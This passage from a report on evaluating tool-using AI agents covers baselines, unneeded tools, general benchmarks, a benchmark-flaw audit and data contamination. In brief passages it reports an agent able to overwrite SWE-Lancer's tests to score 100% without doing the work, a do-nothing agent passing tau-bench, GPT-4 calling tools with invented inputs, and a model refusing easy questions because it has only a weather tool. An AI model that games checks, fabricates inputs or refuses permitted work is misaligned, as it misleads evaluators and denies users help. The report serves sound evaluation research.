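Developers can separate these effects from real losses by running the no-tool baseline twice. The second run shows how many items a model loses when nothing changes, and only losses beyond that number need an explanation. Retention is also more informative if developers calculate it only for items that the model answers correctly in several no-tool runs. On multiple-choice questions, they should rotate the options between those runs, since Sonnet chose C for 101 of the 200 questions when it answered directly, although C was correct for only 48.

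### Why Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the simulator

Gemini 3 Flash lost 17 points when it got the simulator with the outline, compared with its step-by-step score. The record of its runs explains the drop:

| Outcome (of 200 questions) | Outline | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 94 |
| Wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Answer in an unreadable form | 32 | 41 |
| No answer within 24 steps | 117 | 57 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |

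With the outline, the model typically opened files nine times per question, compared with twice when it got the full text. Each call used a step, and on more than half of the questions the model ran out of steps before answering. Its readable answers were nearly always right, though it may have finished mainly the easier questions.

The simulator therefore didn't mislead the model. Most of the loss came from the step limit and an interface that required many small calls, and a model without tools faces neither. Providing the full text instead of the outline doubled the score to 47 per cent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also did better with the full text, by 9.5 and 7.5 points, while the three strongest models did slightly better with the outline and read 11 to 57 per cent less input.

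The agent harness affects scores as much as the interface does. On a random sample of 50 questions, Sonnet scored 80 per cent in the developers' own harness and 60 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's Codex, with 86 per cent against 72 per cent in the developers' harness, although part of that gap may come from a different reasoning setting.

### Where tools helped: from ChemToolAgent to 2026

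A single question set can make tools look essential or useless, depending on its questions. In 2024, Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ChemToolAgent, an agent built on the same two models with 29 tools. They used 14 specialised tasks of 50 questions each and three sets of exam-style questions. The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the tasks and all three exam sets.

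| Questions | GPT-4o alone | With tools | Claude alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a compound from its structure | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Find ingredients for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Predict side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| School and college exams | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
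| Graduate questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Tools helped in all eight comparisons on specialised tasks but in only one of six on exam questions. The exam sets are small, and the 9.5 points that GPT-4o lost with tools on the school and college questions amount to about seven of 70 questions. The individual gaps are therefore uncertain, though scores were lower with tools in five of the six exam comparisons.

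A chemist and two doctoral students then read the GPT-4o agent's mistakes. On the specialised tasks, more than 99 per cent of the errors came from the tools, mostly neural networks that made wrong predictions. On the school and college questions, more than 90 per cent were reasoning errors, typically a slip midway through an otherwise sound solution. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and reading their output distracted the models from the problem, but they didn't test this directly.

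The same division appears in work on models newer than those of 2024. Akinpelu and colleagues took 30 of the hardest tasks in their electricity-market set and ran seven models with and without selected domain tools, such as market databases and a battery calculator. On a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit, every model scored higher with the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.33 to 0.54, GPT-5.2 from 0.25 to 0.48 and GPT-5-mini from 0.11 to 0.18. With only 30 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 0.1 to 0.15. Because they removed only selected tools, the lower scores may not show how the models perform with no tools at all.

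The gains were much smaller with general-purpose tools. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. Eleven models answered them first without tools and then with web search, and all but one could also run code in the second condition. All eleven did better with tools, but the best score, Gemini 4 Argon's, rose only from 54.9 to 56.1 per cent, or about 13 questions. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, from 36.6 to 45.5 per cent.

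Han and colleagues also examined the answers that changed, and attributed 708 corrections and 250 new errors across the eleven models to tool use. Almost half of the corrections came from looking up facts, and more than a third from using code to inspect the image. In nearly half of the new errors, the model combined the tool's information badly with the evidence in the question. They warn that the runs with and without tools may have used different interfaces, so the small gains can't be attributed purely to the tools.

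Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReVision*, found a similar mix of gains and losses in a larger test, which gave Qwen3.5-397B 11,572 questions about images with and without web search and code. With tools, its average accuracy rose from 57.8 to 60.1 per cent, but 9.7 per cent of all the questions went from right to wrong. This implies that the model kept about 83 per cent of its right answers and that about 12 per cent of all the questions went from wrong to right. Its reasoning at each step was also 60 to 90 per cent shorter with tools, depending on the question set. Shorter reasoning may have caused some of the losses, and ordinary variation between runs probably caused others.

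### An unneeded tool can stop a model from answering

Giving a model a tool it doesn't need can lower its score. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten fields and gave them to six models, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same field that could not answer the questions. For example, a model had to name the planet closest to the Sun while it had a tool for looking up astronomical data. The models answered 98.2 per cent of the questions correctly without a tool and 63.5 per cent with the unneeded tool.

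| Model | Right, no tool (%) | Right, unneeded tool (%) | Called the tool (%) | Right, unneeded tool and extra instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

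Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, yet it failed on three in four questions. For example, it named the anemometer correctly without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Counting unneeded calls, as ToolFailBench does on its control tasks, would miss most of these failures. Llama's problem was instead that it called the useless tool on 76 per cent of the questions.

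Of the 2,945 answers that were right without a tool, 1,056 became wrong in the runs with tools, so 64 per cent stayed right. Guessing is a poor explanation for these losses, because the models knew nearly all the answers and wrote them without options to choose from. When Paturi and colleagues placed a successful tool call earlier in the conversation, the models recovered 410 of the lost answers but lost another 232 that had stayed right.

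Adding a four-sentence instruction to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, worked much better for Paturi and colleagues. According to the instruction, tools are optional and provide a narrow set of outside information, and "their availability does not limit your general knowledge" or the questions the model may answer. The model should use a tool only when a question needs that information, and otherwise answer directly instead of refusing or forcing the question into the tool. With this instruction, the average for the six models rose from 63.5 to 88 per cent.

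The instruction also affected results on a separate set of 500 questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B went from calling the tool on 94.4 per cent of them to 72.4 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 84.6 to 79.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4 to 86.8 per cent, while Llama's rose from 35.0 to 87.2 per cent. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore also retest the questions that need tools.

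Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition, with a single tool available, and a Gemini model judged the answers. The six models they tested are older than the current leaders, and two were hardly affected, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about any other model. But a domain question set in which every item needs a tool can't detect a drop on questions that don't need one. The developer of a chemistry agent could add questions such as "How many bonds does carbon usually form?" and run them with and without the tools.

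Models can also rely on tools too much. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) attributes unnecessary calls partly to models' poor estimates of what they can answer without tools and partly to training that rewards only a correct final answer. Changing the rewards cut unnecessary calls by 61 to 67 per cent without lowering accuracy.

### Which comparisons isolate the tool's information

Whether a tool appears to help can depend on the baseline. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open models questions about financial tables. Four models scored higher with tools than when they answered immediately, but all six scored lower with tools than when they reasoned in writing. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55 per cent with written reasoning to 22 per cent with tools. Answering immediately is an unfairly weak baseline here because it gives the model no room to reason, which an agent with tools has.

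Even the comparison with written reasoning changes several things together. *Are Tools All We Need?* describes an experiment that adds them one at a time, using school mathematics problems padded with related but irrelevant text. The only tool was a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini had these results:

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no tools | 90.7 | |
| Prompt in the tool-calling format, still no tools | 86.8 | −4.0 |
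| Tool calls allowed, but the calculator returns nothing useful | 48.8 | −37.9 |
| Working calculator | 76.6 | +27.8 |

The calculator's results added almost 28 points, but the agent still finished 14 points below the same model without tools. The results mostly recovered answers that the model had lost by working in the tool loop. Of the 780 answers that were right with a working calculator and wrong with one that returned nothing, the model had got 744 right by written reasoning alone. The 37.9 points probably overstate how much calling tools lowers accuracy, however, because a model may give up when its calculator never returns a result, and a working calculator wouldn't cause that.

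The common comparisons differ in what they change besides the tool's information:

| Comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Direct answer and tools | room to reason, tool descriptions, call format, step limit, often the answer format |
| Written reasoning and tools | tool descriptions, call format, step limit, sometimes the answer format |
| Constant tools and working tools | nothing in the set-up, but empty replies can change the model's behaviour |
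| Direct answer with and without the tool's result in the prompt | only the length of the prompt |
| No tool and an unneeded tool | the tool description and the option to call it; the tool has no useful information |

Only the third and fourth rows come close to isolating the effect of the tool's information. The PHREEQC comparison belongs in the first two rows, and it also changed the answer format, because the agent had to save its answer letter in a file. ChemToolAgent also added a new prompt and a loop along with its tools. Paturi and colleagues instead measured the effect of having a tool whose information is irrelevant.

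A developer deciding whether to give users the agent or the plain model needs the comparison with written reasoning, because it includes every drawback that users will face. Both runs should use the same wording, final answer line and marking program. If the agent fails more of the items that the plain model got right than a second no-tool run would, the developer can put the tool's result in the prompt for those items. If the model then answers an item correctly, the fault was probably in how it called the tool rather than in how it reads or uses the result.

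## How general agent benchmarks differ

The comparisons so far require someone to build a question set from the agent's own field. Research groups already publish many models' scores on general agent benchmarks, whose tasks come mostly from everyday life and office work, such as finding a fact on the web, changing a flight or sending an email. A developer could save work by picking the model with the best general score, but only if models that score well on general benchmarks also score well on the field's questions.

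### The four suites that CACTUS cites

McNaughton and colleagues wrote that they followed the example of general benchmarking suites, citing API-Bank, ToolTalk, Gentopia and ToolBench. All four date from 2023 and differ from CACTUS more than a reader would expect from the citation.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests models on dialogues in which a user asks for something and the model has to call the right tools. It has 73 working tools, such as a weather forecast, and 314 dialogues, written by computer science students, that contain 753 calls. In 214 dialogues the model is told which tools it has. In the other 100 it first has to find them with a search tool, and in half of those it also has to plan a chain of calls from one request. A call is correct if it makes the same database query or change as the expected call and returns the same result. A separate score, ROUGE-L, measures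 how similar the wording of the model's reply is to a reference reply, so a correct reply that is worded differently scores lower.

Each item in *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023) is a scripted conversation between a user and an assistant with 28 tools for things like calendars, email and alarms. Farn and Shin wrote the 78 conversations by hand, 50 of them from scenarios that GPT-4 had suggested. At each turn, the model receives the correct history up to that point, so an early mistake doesn't affect later turns. A conversation passes only if the model makes every expected call and takes no wrong action, meaning a call that changes something, such as deleting an alarm. Unnecessary searches don't count against it.

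GPT-4 passed 50 per cent of the 50 harder conversations, and GPT-3.5 passed 26 per cent. In about a third of the turns it failed, GPT-4 called a tool before the user had supplied the details, typically with invented inputs. CACTUS can't test for this fault, because every question contains its SMILES string. GPT-5.6-terra did little better in the 2026 rewording study by Chen and colleagues, though the two studies may have used different success rules.

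GentBench, the test set for the agent-building platform Gentopia, is closer to CACTUS because most of its items are separate questions with known answers. In *Gentopia*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the questions mainly from public datasets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They kept only those that GPT-3.5 got wrong, with GPT-4 as the grader, so that agents would need tools. But as with the GSM8K problems in ToolQA, one failed attempt is weak evidence that a question needs a tool. Some graders mark answers right or wrong, while others give a score, compare two answers or run the agent's code. Part of the set is private, for testing agents that people submit to the platform.

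Two collections are named ToolBench. McNaughton and colleagues cite the one from Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*. The other, described in *CheMatAgent*, consists of programs from the online marketplace RapidAPI, and *Quality Matters* found its training examples faulty.

The ToolBench that CACTUS cites has eight tasks with about 100 test cases each. Each item consists of a written goal and descriptions of the available functions, which number from two for an online shop to 108 for Google Sheets. For most tasks, a program runs the model's calls and checks the outcome, so the model can succeed by an unexpected route. In one spreadsheet item, the model must change the price of beef to 10, which requires working out that the price is in cell C2. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 completed 99.0 per cent of the weather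 cases but only 68.6 per cent of the spreadsheet ones.

### GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that people find simple but that take several steps to answer. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that require web browsing, reasoning and reading files such as spreadsheets and images. People answered 92 per cent of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15 per cent. The answers to 300 of the questions are private. *AIOS* (2024) describes GAIA's three levels of difficulty. Level 1 questions take at most five steps, Level 2 questions take five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions take longer sequences of steps.

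GAIA grades only the final answer, as a domain question set does. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) describes the grading rule as an exact match with a single stored answer. The paper's main measure is pass@N, which is the same as pass@k, and it reports pass@1 unless otherwise specified. Pass@1 is close to first-try accuracy, and scores for larger N are not comparable with it.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) prints in full a Level 1 question that shows how much exact matching depends on wording. The question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at its closest approach, at his record pace. The closest distance is about 356,000 kilometres and his pace is about 21 kilometres per hour, so the run would take roughly 17,000 hours. The phrase "thousand hours" suggests an answer of 17, but the instructions to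 round to the nearest 1,000 hours and leave out comma separators suggest 17000, and an exact match can accept only one of them.

Recent GAIA results include the cost of each run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for 14 models on the 165 questions with public answers, using two agent harnesses. The table shows five of these runs.

| Model | Agent harness | Accuracy (%) | Cost of the run |
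|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | HAL Generalist Agent | 64.8 | $666 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | HAL Generalist Agent | 64.2 | $122 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | Open Deep Research | 62.8 | $360 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | HAL Generalist Agent | 58.2 | $73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Open Deep Research | 57.6 | $1,686 |

These models date from 2025, so today's best agents probably score higher. The top two results differ by one question, but one run cost more than five times as much as the other. Even the cheapest run in the table cost about 44 cents per question, whereas a small model can finish CACTUS on one graphics processor in under an hour.

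### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard mainly tests whether a model can write a correct tool call. In its basic items, the model gets a request and descriptions of one or more functions. A program checks the function's name and each input against the accepted values, without running the call. This method can reject a correct call if an input is written in an unlisted form, as happened with "Miami, FL" in tests by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor.

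Later versions include longer tasks. Version 3, from 2024, added multi-turn conversations in simulated systems, such as a file system, and checks the system's final state. Version 4, from 2025, added web search and memory. Hu and colleagues describe the same shift across the field, from checking single calls to checking whether an agent completes a whole task. A leaderboard score therefore means little without the version number. For example, the version 2 results Meta reported for its Llama 3.2 models can't be compared with overall scores from version 4.

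### τ-bench and τ²-Bench

In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop, and a language model plays the customer. The agent has written rules and tools that read and change a database of bookings or orders. The marking program compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, also checks the agent's replies for required text. An agent that promises to change a flight but never changes it therefore fails.

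τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, has 278 tasks and includes telephone support, where the simulated customer also has tools and the agent may have to talk the customer through using them. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, ran ten models three times each on 50 of these tasks. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest average, 63.0 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest, 20.0 per cent.

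### The benchmarks and CACTUS compared

| Test | Source of items | Tools per item | Steps | What is marked | User's part | Main cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | dialogues by students | a few, or a search over 73 | 2.4 calls on average | calls and wording of replies | scripted | 98 person-days for tools, $8 per dialogue |
| ToolTalk | handwritten conversations | 28 | one call, or at least three | calls and wrong actions | scripted | 28 simulated tools, 78 conversations |
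| GentBench | mostly public datasets | chosen by the agent's developer | varies | mostly final answers | none | filtering questions with two models |
| ToolBench | new tasks and three older datasets | 2 to 108 | one or several | mostly the outcome of running the calls | none | test cases with reference calls |
| GAIA | questions by people | chosen by the agent's developer | up to five, up to ten, or more | final answer | none | writing and checking 466 questions |
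| Berkeley leaderboard | requests with function descriptions | varies | one call to long tasks | calls, or final state | scripted | accepted values for every input |
| τ-bench | service requests with rules | all tools of one business | a whole conversation | final state and required text | simulated | database, tools, rules and a simulated customer |
| CACTUS | 10 templates, 100 molecules | 5 or 10 | one call | final answer | none | templates and a script |

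CACTUS took little work to build because its tools already existed and a script supplied the answers. API-Bank's engineers had to write tools before anyone could write dialogues, and the team then discarded 86 of the first 400 for faults. The extra work makes it possible to test behavior that a single question can't, such as whether an agent waits for missing details or changes the wrong booking.

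Each benchmark is most informative about tasks like its own. The basic Berkeley items test whether a model supplies the correct tool names and inputs, which is most of what CACTUS requires, but not whether it interprets the results correctly. GAIA suits research assistants that have to combine many sources. τ-bench suits agents that change records under a company's rules, which a chemistry calculator never does. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* similarly distinguishes general tests of tool selection from its own pricing tasks, which also require reasoning about chemistry.

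### Whether a model's rank carries over

Li and colleagues report scores for ten models on seven benchmarks, which can be used to check how well general rankings agree. The table gives the scores, in per cent, of five of the models on three of the benchmarks. MCP-Bench tests tool use across many services, and MathHay consists of calculation questions about long documents.

| Model | τ²-Bench | τ²-Bench with all tools | MCP-Bench | MathHay |
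|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.0 | 26.0 | 67.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 95.9 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 68.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 96.1 | 32.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 82.3 | 54.7 |

Of the ten models, GPT-OSS-120B ranked first on τ²-Bench and last on MCP-Bench, although both test tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on MCP-Bench and last on MathHay. GPT-5 ranked first or second on all three benchmarks.

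Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across the ten models, it is about −0.3 between τ²-Bench and MCP-Bench and 0.1 between τ²-Bench and MathHay. It is about 0.7 between the two coding benchmarks in the study and 0.6 between the two web-search benchmarks. So rankings carried over fairly well between tests of similar tasks, but not between τ²-Bench and MCP-Bench, although both are labelled "tool use".

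The evidence is weak. With ten models, a correlation of −0.3 is compatible with true values from about −0.8 to 0.4. A score near 50 per cent on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so some of the ranking on τ²-Bench is due to chance. None of the seven benchmarks is a set of short questions from one field, so the result is only indirect evidence about CACTUS.

Giving the models more tools also changed their ranking. When Li and colleagues gave them the tools of all seven benchmarks at once (second column of the table), GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B lost about half their scores or more, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost one point and moved into first place. A general score measured with a short list of tools is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform with a long one.

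General benchmark scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist. The developer can drop models that write bad tool calls on the Berkeley leaderboard, then run the domain set on several of the rest, including cheaper ones.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

A general score is also only as good as the benchmark's marking. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to audit ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA and τ-bench. The checklist covers three things:

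- Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability under test. The checks include whether the answers are out of the agent's reach and whether a reference solver completes every task.
- Outcome validity means that a pass really indicates success. These checks depend on how the benchmark marks its tasks, for example by matching text, running code or comparing databases.
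- Reporting covers what the benchmark's makers tell its users, such as margins of error and the scores of trivial agents.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten fell short in reporting.

In 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passed all these tasks and scored 38 per cent, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In the shop tasks, the empty agent scored 6 per cent. An agent that copied all the data into its reply scored 40 per cent on the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent on the shop tasks.

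The 38 per cent is a guessing baseline, like the score for always answering "yes". Measuring pass^k doesn't remove it, because an agent that does nothing passes the same tasks in every run. Reporting results for the forbidden requests separately would make the problem obvious.

GAIA did better in Zhu and colleagues' assessment, which found that it specifies the answer format and that its answers are too complex to guess. They marked it down for not stating tool versions, having no reference solver and giving no standard way to handle failed web requests. They counted its environment as fixed, which is doubtful. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* gives live web results as one reason the same agent can get the same GAIA question right in one run and wrong in the next.

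### Which flaws a fixed question set avoids

The table lists the main faults that the audit found or confirmed and whether a set like CACTUS would have them.

| Benchmark and what it tests | Fault | Effect on scores | In a fixed question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service | doing nothing passes some tasks | 38% for an empty agent | avoided, since an empty reply is wrong, but a constant "yes" can do as well |
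| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | the agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without doing the work | shared if the agent can open the answer file |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent on browser tasks | avoided with frozen data, shared with live data |
| BIRD, database queries | a question has two correct answers | correct answers can fail | shared |
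| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | the tests try too few kinds of input | 31 points too high | avoided, since there is no code to test |
| WebArena, using websites | marking accepts extra text and empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high | shared with loose text matching or a careless judge |

One question in BIRD asks for details of "the country with the smallest population". If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one, but the answer key matches only one of these results. The flight questions in ToolQA have the same weakness.

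CACTUS would easily pass some checks because the script that made its answer key also serves as a reference solver, and no customer or website changes between runs. It would lose points because nobody validated the answer key externally, and because the preprint reports neither margins of error nor the score of a trivial agent, such as one that answers every yes/no question with the same word.

A question set can also have the τ-bench fault if it includes items on which the tool is made to fail, because an agent that always reports a failure passes all of those items.

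### Repairs since the audit

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair two faults in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. The first involved an attack in which the agent makes the database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The marking program counted this attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. This error inflated scores by 32.5 points. The second fault appeared in trial runs, when agents kept passing one particular attack because they could reach the target server directly, without going through the application. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points.

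Some general agent benchmarks have corrected versions. OSWorld-Verified, from July 2025, repaired tasks that website changes had broken, and τ²-Bench includes fixes to the original τ-bench code. Scores from older and newer releases are hard to compare, so a developer who quotes a general benchmark score should name the release as well as the model. Running a do-nothing agent on the chosen release takes a few minutes and gives a baseline for every other score.

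## What a domain question set cannot show

Even if a developer balances the answer key, chooses sensible tolerances, varies the wording and runs a no-tool baseline, the score will leave some things unknown. Some of these gaps come from how sets like CACTUS generate their questions, and others appear after the developer publishes the set or updates the tools.

### Agreement with the tool

If a tool computes the answer key, the score is the share of questions on which the agent agrees with the tool. For some CACTUS questions, agreeing with the tool means being correct. TPSA is defined as a sum of fixed contributions, so a calculator that adds them correctly gives the right value. But whether a compound reaches the brain depends on what happens in a living body, and the BOILED-Egg model only predicts this from two computed properties. If an experiment showed that ethyl nitrite doesn't reach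 the brain, an agent that answered "no" and cited the experiment would be marked wrong, because the key is "yes".

McNaughton and colleagues reply that they were testing tool use, not the tools, and that many studies already rely on RDKit. This defence is sound for the question they asked, because if a test counted the tool's mistakes against the agent, a developer couldn't tell which of the two to fix. But a chemist who reads 97 per cent as the chance that an answer is true would still be misled.

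Suppose the brain tool agrees with experiments on 90 of 100 compounds and the agent agrees with the tool on 97. The agent then agrees with experiments on 87 to 93 compounds, depending on whether the tool was right or wrong about the three on which the agent and the tool differ.

An agent can also match the answer key and still be wrong if faulty code produced the key. Krohn-Grimberghe found errors in the calculators behind MedCalc-Bench, including the factor for converting a fentanyl patch dose to an equivalent amount of morphine. The code used 0.13, while US guidance from 2022 gives 2.4. An agent that called this calculator would have matched the key every time, using a factor about 18 times too small.

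The developer can remedy this by checking a sample of the tool's outputs against an outside source. For a predicted property, the developer can collect 20 or 30 compounds with published measurements and report the tool's accuracy on them next to the agent's score. For a defined property such as TPSA, comparing against a second chemistry program is enough.

### One call with a clean input

Every CACTUS question names the property, supplies the SMILES string and needs one tool call. A chemist is more likely to ask which of five compounds to make first. To answer that, an agent has to decide which properties matter, find the structures, call several tools and weigh conflicting results. An agent could score 100 per cent on CACTUS without being able to do any of this.

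Simple sets also saturate, meaning strong models answer nearly every question correctly and the scores no longer separate them. Mistral-7b already scored 97 per cent in 2024, so a better model could gain only 30 questions.

Krohn-Grimberghe estimated how close a newer model comes to the ceiling on MedCalc-Bench when the prompt includes the formula. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, solved 902 of 1,100 questions. He gave the 198 it missed to GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, and it solved 140, for a combined total of 1,042, or 94.7 per cent. This figure is probably slightly too high for GPT-5.2, because it assumes that GPT-5.2 would also have solved everything the weaker model did. Of the 58 questions neither model solved, he traced 19 to errors in the answer key or the marking, judged 10 ambiguous and attributed 29 to the model. Half of the remaining errors were therefore not clearly the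 model's fault, and a gap of a point or two between strong models on this set would mean little.

Models still have room to improve on other domain sets. Su, Long and colleagues (*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, 2026) ran six open models on ToolQA and MedCalc-Bench, with and without a written guide to the right method. With the guide, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, improved from 36.4 to 52.3 per cent on ToolQA and from 58.2 to 84.5 per cent on MedCalc-Bench. A low score doesn't prove that a set is demanding, though. Some of ToolQA's difficulty comes from unstated conventions and a search tool that cuts off its results.

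Longer tasks are harder even if each step is easy. If its errors were independent, an agent that gets 97 per cent of single calls right would complete five in a row 86 per cent of the time and ten in a row 74 per cent. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tested chains of calls directly. Its program generates sets of functions in which some need the output of others, and the model has to work out the order of calls that leads to a target value. The developer can set the length of the chain and the number of distracting functions.

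Success fell sharply as the chains of tool calls grew longer. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, and newer models would probably get further. Strong models often wrote valid calls but passed on a wrong or outdated value from an earlier step. A one-call question can't reveal this fault because it has no earlier step.

A saturated set is still useful as a regression test, which a developer runs after every change to check that nothing has broken. A score near 100 per cent is ideal here, since any real drop stands out. To test planning, the developer can build chained questions from the same ten tools, such as "Which of these five molecules has the lowest TPSA among those that pass the rule of five?" A script can still compute the answers to these, but experts have to mark questions of judgement, such as which compound to make first.

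### Questions that models have already seen

The CACTUS questions are public, so they may be in the training data of any model trained since 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports this problem in a set of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, with 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set.

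The problem also affects base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which four of them received a few solved examples and one test question, and kept writing past the answer. The paper counts an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its stored answer when neither was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, did this for 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and for 80 per cent of GSM8K, from which ToolQA takes its mathematics questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9 per cent of HumanEval and 1 per cent of GSM8K.

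When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 sets fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment can understate a model's ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score, for example, is 3.7 per cent, which can't be its real ability at Python. Its fair average lies between 68.6 and 85.2 per cent, so the test shows that ERNIE's lead is unreliable but doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four.

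An agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) logged the searches of Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent came across the question with its answer in nearly a quarter of cases. It got at least 95 per cent of those questions right.

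The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most about 4 per cent. That estimate compares questions with and without leaks and assumes that both groups are equally difficult. Anthropic checked more directly on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It flagged 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 agents had reached by an unintended route, blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

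For a set like CACTUS, contamination is the easiest limit to deal with, because the script can produce new questions from any list of molecules. Some evidence suggests that new questions help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct parts of a question that can't be inferred from its meaning, which they could do reliably only from memory. All three models succeeded much less often on newly generated finance and machine-learning questions than on existing public ones.

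If the agent can search the web, Wang and colleagues recommend running it in a closed environment and publishing its search logs. Developers who can't keep a question set private themselves may soon be able to contribute it to NIST. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that a programme announced in July 2026 lets outside experts contribute question sets, which NIST keeps hidden from model developers and uses to test leading models.

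### A thousand questions from ten templates

The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per template. With ρ at 0.3, ToolQA's 1,430 template questions are equivalent to about 330 independent ones. The reduction is much larger for CACTUS, which has 100 questions per template compared with about 12 in ToolQA. The table shows how this affects a score of 85 per cent on 1,000 questions.

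| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 92 | ±7.3 |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 33 | ±12.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 20 | ±15.7 |

Values of this size do occur. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic guide to the statistics of model evaluations, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error of real scores with and without an allowance for related questions. Squaring the ratio of the first to the second gives the design effect, and from that a rough ρ for each set if its groups are about the same size.

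| Set | What the related questions share | Questions | Groups | Ratio of errors | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a reading passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | one problem in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | a reading passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

With equal numbers of items per template, a developer can skip ρ and work from the template scores. Miller's formula then reduces to

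standard error = √(Σ(p_t − p̄)²) / T

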